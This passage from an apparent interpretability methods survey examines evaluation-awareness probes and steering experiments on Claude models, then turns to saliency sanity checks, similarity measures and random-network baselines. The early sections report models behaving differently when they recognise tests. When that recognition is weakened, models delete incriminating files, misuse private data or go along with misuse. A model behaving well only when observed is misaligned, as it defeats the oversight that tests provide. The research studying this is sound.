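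The experiment first requires a representation to weaken. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for one in the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from pairs of short exchanges. In one pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the reply is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the average difference in activations between the two versions.

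The probe distinguished prompts labelled as testing from those labelled as deployment (ordinary use after release) with an area under the ROC curve of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably a little too high. The probe also classified most of the prompts in three of four existing deception tests as test-like, including every prompt in a test about insider trading.

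These controls rule out two simple shortcuts, but test prompts also differ from ordinary ones in style. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more formatting, and that the probe also responded to users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that a probe meant to detect whether a model recognises a test can instead detect the prompt's format. When the researchers rewrote deployment prompts in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language. A second probe, trained on paired prompts to separate format from context, misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted prompts and recognised all the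 casually worded tests. The model's activations therefore seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use, but a probe can score well without finding that distinction. Neither probe classified harmful requests from AdvBench or HarmBench as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test. This removes the formatting problem, though the probe might still detect words associated with testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies the earlier method, with Nguyen and colleagues' training data, to models of different sizes. If larger models are also more sensitive to format, that could explain some of the increase in measured evaluation awareness.

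Nguyen and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour with the probe's direction. They told Llama to answer badly on purpose when asked about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations, recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but one of the more effective features, at about 22%, represented Japanese emoticons, which illustrates why these experiments need unrelated directions as a control. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

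### Weakening the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In late 2025, Anthropic altered representations of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document on the model's abilities and safety published with the model, gives the results. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

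The researchers first compared an early copy of the model with the final one. The sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests included ones they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". For the honeypots, they measured the features on the prompts alone, so the increase couldn't come from the model's remarks about being tested.

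They then assembled 14 directions, consisting of these four features, six related ones and four differences between contrasting prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". To weaken a direction d, they changed the activations h at every token:

new h = h − s·d

The number s sets the strength of the change. A misaligned action here means doing the wrong thing that the scenario offers.

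| Test | Unaltered replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, weakening any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. As a control, the researchers altered ten random features by the same amount as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. The comparison is less exact for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because those directions varied in size.

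The control makes it unlikely that the highest rates were due to chance, but they are the largest results from 14 attempts, and the researchers had tuned the strength to make the effects as visible as possible. Most of the directions produced either no misaligned actions or rates between 1% and 5%, where 1% represents a single scenario. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% rate of the unaltered previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

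Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Before any directions were weakened, the early copy misbehaved only slightly more often than the final model. Weakening the same directions in both increased misaligned actions more in the early copy. Anthropic therefore thinks that training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The comparison is inexact because the early copy stopped mentioning tests when almost any of the directions was weakened, so the final model may have kept more of its ability to recognise them.

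The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody interferes with them. They collected 1,000 of the early copy's replies to the honeypots and considered only those that didn't mention a test. Among these, the activity of the four original features predicted which replies were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features have some influence on normal behaviour but explain little of the variation between replies.

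### Later models

The problem soon affected which results Anthropic published. Its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, leaves out the full results from three families of extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that they were tests.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of encouraging test recognition, including anything resembling a honeypot. The model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers weakened the directions linked to test recognition, misaligned behaviour rose modestly in automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the other parts. But random features had a similar, weaker effect, so some of the rise was probably due to the disturbance itself. Results on research sabotage and on a scenario about framing someone for crimes didn't change. Blackmail increased slightly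 with some of the directions but not with random ones.

Anthropic inferred that recognising tests has noticeably less influence on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different directions and somewhat different tests, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

The effect has remained modest in later cards. In Claude Opus 4.6, weakening the directions mainly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, according to the card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern, with little effect on deception. In its June 2026 summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour.

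Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voice suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. In a different measurement, from the models' system card, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

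These figures come from a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge's opinion that recognition influenced a choice doesn't show what the model would have chosen without it. The earlier interventions addressed that question.

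### Recognition of a test, or suspicion in general

The features altered in Sonnet 4.5 seem to represent something broader than "this is a test". The "fake or suspicious content" feature responds to false statements and made-up terms, and makes the model more likely to output words like "fraud". The "machine-generated text" feature responds to boilerplate and nonsense. A real email from a swindler might activate both.

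If these features represent suspicion, weakening them could make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing in real use as well as in tests. The extra misaligned actions would then show that the model needs suspicion to behave well, not that it behaves worse when nobody is testing it. In the audits of Sonnet 4.5, the extra misaligned actions consisted mostly of going along with harmful instructions, as this explanation would predict. One transcript fits the explanation less well, because the model had evidently noticed the rule it broke. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature weakened, it trained another system on private user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy.

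The card for Opus 4.6 offers two similar interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, and would do so in real conditions too. thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test. For example, researchers could weaken the same directions while the model handles genuine misuse attempts from ordinary use. If it refused less often there too, that would support the second interpretation.

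The directions made from contrasting prompts come closer to the intended meaning. One contrasts an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having an ordinary conversation. Weakening this direction led Sonnet 4.5 to delete incriminating files it had otherwise refused to delete, although its refusal hadn't mentioned a test. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, but it is a single example, and the word "simulated" again makes the prompts differ in artificiality as well as testing. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that its directions mix recognition with ethical behaviour, though none of the contrasting prompts mentions good or bad conduct.

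Even clear evidence that a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test wouldn't establish that the model is deceiving its testers. Anthropic points out that recognising the test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Too much damage or too little change

In the deleted-files example, the altered model didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual even among misaligned replies. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may have impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled replies from their counts, but this wouldn't remove fluent replies affected by worse judgement.

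The random features are only a partial control, because changes of equal size need not be equally disruptive. Gurnee and colleagues found that later layers amplify some directions much more than others. The chosen features were also active on the test prompts, while a random feature may have had no role there. A stricter control would weaken features that are just as active on the same prompts but concern something else. One candidate is a feature for business email, which also became more active on the blackmail scenarios during training.

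For Opus 4.5, the researchers limited the strength of the alteration to a quarter of the average size of the activations, about the most they could use without causing strange output. At that strength, the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the alteration leaves knowledge intact, and there was no sign that the model had been underperforming on purpose. But biology questions require little of the judgement that the honeypots test.

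The opposite problem is that the intervention may leave most of the recognition in place. According to thezvi, it made Opus 4.6 mention a test less often but had less effect on recognition that the model didn't voice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks this in a model that produces a known marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering its activations reduced it less. A small effect on behaviour in a system card could therefore mean either that the behaviour hardly depends on recognition or that steering hardly changed the recognition.

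Changing the prompt is a stronger intervention, but its results are harder to interpret. In a tentative test of one honeypot, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 clearly responded to the line, but the line may have acted as a hint to behave well.

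*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) avoids such announcements by rewriting test prompts in the style of ordinary requests while keeping their meaning. Another model writes seven versions of each prompt, and the researchers keep the one that scores as most deployment-like on the probe released by Nguyen and colleagues. If that probe responds partly to formatting, the selected version may be the most plainly formatted rather than the most realistic.

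## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, a hypothesis implied something about a quantity inside a network, and researchers measured that quantity.

| Hypothesis | Quantity measured | Kind of measurement | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training works because layers' inputs stay stable and the sharpness stays below 2/η | Shift in the inputs; sharpness | Observation and intervention | Same noise in a plain network; other step sizes | Both abandoned |
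| Some internal quantity, such as low sharpness, explains why large networks generalise | More than 40 quantities | Mostly observation | Random labels; one training setting changed at a time | No quantity reliable so far |
| A general method forms before test accuracy jumps | Loss with only the key frequencies, and without them | Ablation | Removing all the other frequencies | Confirmed for modular addition |
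| Othello-GPT represents the board | Probe accuracy; errors after an edit | Decoding and intervention | Untrained network; predictions without the edit | Confirmed, with different labels |
| Tracing shows where a model stores a fact | Probability restored; success of edits | Patching and weight editing | Edits at other layers | Abandoned for single facts |
| Activations distinguish true statements from false ones | Probe accuracy; effect of adding a direction | Decoding and intervention | Probable and improbable text | Partly confirmed for simple statements |
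| Claude plans rhymes and can report its internal states | Changes in a line or a report | Intervention | Trials with nothing inserted | Confirmed in some poems; reports unreliable |
| Good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test | Misaligned actions | Intervention | Random features | Partly confirmed, with smaller effects in later models |

The study of curvature had the most exact predictions, because a formula gave the limit on curvature for each step size and version of momentum before training. The predictions for the Othello edits were nearly as exact, since the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the edited board. Causal tracing began with no such prediction. Its grid of effects was bound to have a peak somewhere, and the claim that the peak marks where the model stores a fact became testable only when Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing results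 predicted the success of each edit. The planning experiment fell in between. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their result, but they hadn't said in advance how often a plan should appear.

Researchers intervened in every case, but in the studies of generalisation they mostly changed the training settings, which altered sharpness along with other properties of the models. That is a large part of why the role of flatness is still unclear. The ROME edits showed that intervening is not enough, because an intervention supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have failed if the hypothesis were false.

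Later researchers overturned several of the original conclusions. They usually reproduced the numbers but found that people had misinterpreted them. The first detection rate for deceptive answers is an exception. The claims about Claude have had the least outside testing.

Researchers might have caught some of these mistakes sooner if they had tested the measurement before using it to test the hypothesis. There is now a fair amount of research on how to do that.

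### Does it respond to what it claims to measure?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score for, say, "bird". For a model with two inputs and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. Researchers had proposed many refinements, often guided by how good the pictures looked.

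Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps in both tests should differ greatly from those of the normally trained network.

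Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its picture of a bird stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random.

Two popular methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", gave more confusing results. The outline of the bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The new maps still correlated with the original if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once if they kept the signs. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the map is 0 there whatever the gradient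 is. The digit therefore stands out even if the network has learned nothing about digits. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the images. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that each network had learned to classify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So a method that fails the original test can still depend on the network in other settings. But a map that stays the same when the weights become random contains no information about those weights, and a user with ordinary photographs can't tell this by looking at the map.

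Numerical measures can fail in similar ways. Researchers have several formulas for how similar two networks' representations are, and the formulas disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging each formula by whether it responds to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity).

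They focused on three measures. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds combinations of activations in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes how similar each pair of inputs is in each network's activations, then compares the two sets of similarities. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then sums the remaining squared differences.

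PWCCA did badly on specificity. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those along which they vary least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two models trained from different random starts. Before any deletion, a probe on this layer classified sentence sentiment with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

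| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formula for CKA explains its poor result. If two representations have the same directions and differ only in their sizes a and b along each one, then

CKA similarity = Σa²b² / √(Σa⁴ × Σb⁴)

If the components have sizes 10, 3, 3 and 3, deleting the last three gives a similarity of 10,000 / √(10,243 × 10,000), or 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The similarity stays high because the fourth powers let the largest component dominate. The Procrustes distance for the same deletion, after the usual rescaling, is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2.

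Ding and colleagues then turned these two tests into a benchmark by calculating, for many pairs of representations, the rank correlation between the measured distance and the difference in what the representations could do. CKA did slightly better than the others when the representations came from different layers (0.905 on the sentiment task, compared with 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for PWCCA). It did clearly worse when they differed in deleted components (0.751, compared with 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.870 for PWCCA). Procrustes, the oldest and least used of the three, was consistently close to the best. But no measure predicted how networks trained from different random starts would differ on certain unusual inputs. On a test involving numbers, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

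The benchmark also contradicted its designers' initial assumption that differences between random starts were noise. On a difficult test of inference, 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random numbers used for fine-tuning had accuracies from 0 to nearly 60%, and all three measures partly tracked these differences. This affects Regnault's test, in which readings from two such networks should agree. If they don't, a researcher should check whether the networks behave alike before concluding that the instrument is faulty.

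A good score on such a benchmark isn't conclusive, because the benchmark covers only the functions someone thought to include. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen beforehand, while the networks' behaviour hardly changed. Ding and colleagues suggest extending the approach to other interpretability tools by building models with a known peculiarity, such as a hidden trigger that makes them misclassify certain inputs, and checking whether the tool reveals it.

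### Does it report a finding where there is none?

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

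*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, where the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights. It ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained BERT model and looked for signs of sentiment. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the usual level of significance, and a probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

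Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it would have in the salmon study. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so words like "awful" leave a trace that a probe can learn to use. The random network's score is therefore a better baseline than chance, as the score on random labels is in a control task.

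Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. To assign meanings to thousands of features, researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most, then score how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from random networks get similar scores to those from trained ones. A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and such features can exist in a network that has learned nothing. The features found in trained models may still be useful, but a high score is not evidence that training produced them. Researchers need further evidence to show that, such as an intervention.

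*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for saliency maps, circuits and methods that match a network to an algorithm by intervening on the network. It recommends routinely running the full analysis on a randomised network. For probing, this eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Instead of randomising all the weights, a researcher can reset a single block to test whether that block matters, or use a copy saved partway through training.

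Several of the eight cases included controls, such as the trials with no inserted thought and the random features altered in Claude. But an untrained network can be too weak a baseline, as it was in the second Othello study.

### Do several explanations fit equally well?

A finding that depends on what a network learned can still have more than one explanation, which is a particular problem in the study of circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and their connections that researchers believe produces a certain behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents circuits as a way to explain behaviour that comes from components working together across layers, which a list of separate features would not capture.

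Suppose a network must output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Two of its units, P and Q, each compute this, and the network outputs "yes" if either is active. One researcher removes everything except P, sees that the network still works, and reports that P is the circuit. Another does the same with Q. A third removes P alone, then Q alone, sees no change either time, and concludes that neither unit matters.

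In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks that compute simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, more than one explanation met the standards that interpretability researchers normally use. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms matched the network's internal states under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same activations.

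*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the problem, which need different remedies. With probes and sparse autoencoders, many explanations fit the same data, so it helps to restrict which ones are allowed, for example by using only linear probes. With ablation and circuits, the network itself may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as with P and Q, and researchers then need more interventions, such as removing both units at once.

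Othello-GPT, one of the eight cases, has two ways of finding legal moves late in a game, so more than one explanation can fit the same behavior. Researchers can still tell rival explanations apart when the explanations predict different measurements, as the clock and pizza algorithms did.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits written into a network by hand came close to the ideal, which is a useful check on the tests. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

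The network with P and Q shows why it is worth running all three tests. P alone preserves the behaviour, so a researcher who tested only for that would have reported a success. P also has no unnecessary parts, but the behaviour survives when P is removed, so P doesn't contain all of it. P and Q together contain the whole behaviour, but one of them is unnecessary. No circuit passes all three tests, which is the right result because the network has a redundant part.

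How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions, so two explanations can both be good if they answer those questions correctly. This works well for predicting or controlling a network, but less well for testing a hypothesis about which mechanism the network uses. If the hypothesis is that a model stores a fact in one layer, an equally good case for another layer counts against it.

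### Is the number calibrated?

Like a thermometer, a measure of networks can respond to changes in what it measures, stay steady when nothing changes, and still have its zero in the wrong place. The best example concerns a claim that many people found exciting.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging on one representation of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should represent that world.

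They gave three reasons to expect this: fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. If they are right, the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in networks with one simple task might shrink as networks learn more. They also named limits, since a caption can't convey everything about seeing a solar eclipse and no picture easily expresses a belief in free speech.

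To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to the picture, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the caption. They then counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the fraction that matched, so two matches give 0.2. Better language models had higher scores, and the highest reached 0.16. The researchers left open whether 0.16 out of a possible 1 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

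Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. But on other measures of similarity, unrelated models can score much higher. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of a model can raise its score in two ways. With CKA, the expected score for unrelated representations grows with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs, and some models in this comparison had eight activations per input. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Larger models will therefore seem to converge even if they have nothing in common.

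Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent improvement disappears after calibration.

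Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 with CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 with the Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 with the measure based on neighbours. The Procrustes distance had done very well in Ding and colleagues' tests, but those tests mostly compared representations of the same width, so they couldn't reveal a bias that depends on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

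Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this much holds. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, and two models can agree because the set contains no closer match. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million pictures instead, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models found closer matches, but not the same ones. The vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

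Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million is a much harder test, so some drop was to be expected. But agreement between models trained on the same kind of input stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of it, so the models do agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is this same coarse agreement, measured in a small sample. They also found that the link between stronger language models and better alignment levels off in recent models.

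An untrained baseline supports the same conclusion. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Similar architecture alone evidently produces a high score, and training made the models less alike by this measure. Some of the 0.864 may come from the width effect that Gröger and colleagues described.

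Others still consider the evidence for convergence strong. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", while noting that the measures are inconsistent and that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards. Part of the disagreement is about how much similarity counts as convergence. The 2026 results favour the sceptics on the narrower question of whether larger models organise pictures and captions in the same detailed way.

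### The case for looking before measuring

All these checks assume that researchers know what they want to measure. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, 2024) that interpretability researchers often don't. A mature science has well-understood quantities and a short list of rival theories, so researchers can use a single number to choose between them. Interpretability has neither, and researchers haven't settled whether "features" are the right thing to look for. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, so he couldn't have found the right explanation by using measurements to choose from his list.

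They argue that precise numbers can create a false impression of rigour in such a field. A researcher defines a metric, says that it corresponds to some interesting property, and measures it carefully, with error bars. The error bars don't show whether the metric tracks the property, which is the weak point. In an example from their own group, a change to the training of sparse autoencoders looked very promising in the summary statistics, and people saw that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features.

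Olah and Jermyn want researchers to treat qualitative observation as a full part of the science. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells needed no statistics, because the pattern was too detailed to be noise or a fault in the microscope. Counting cells came later and depended on knowing that there were cells to count. They also say that observation and measurement often support each other.

In some of the eight cases, researchers learned what to measure by first inspecting the model. Nanda found the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello-GPT after looking at single neurons, and more precise probes for black and white pieces would not have revealed them. The progress measures for modular addition came from noticing waves in a network's weights.

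But looking at a network's internals is also easy to get wrong, as Olah and Jermyn acknowledge. They give the example of saliency maps, which can be striking but may mostly reflect the input image. People had judged these maps by eye for years before Adebayo and colleagues established this by randomising the networks' weights. Readable features can mislead in a similar way, since they also appear in random transformers. Often only a control can show whether a pattern comes from the network or from its input.

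A measurement can also be useful without a complete list of theories. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't have thought of nuclear fusion, but they could calculate that a Sun made of burning coal would last only a few thousand years, so they knew that explanation was wrong. Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment similarly undermined the internal covariate shift explanation, and it would have done so even if they'd had no theory to replace it.

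The objection is strongest when a name implies more than the evidence supports, as with the features that Anthropic linked to recognizing tests. An exact count of misaligned actions couldn't show what those features represent, and some of the best clues came from reading what the altered model wrote.
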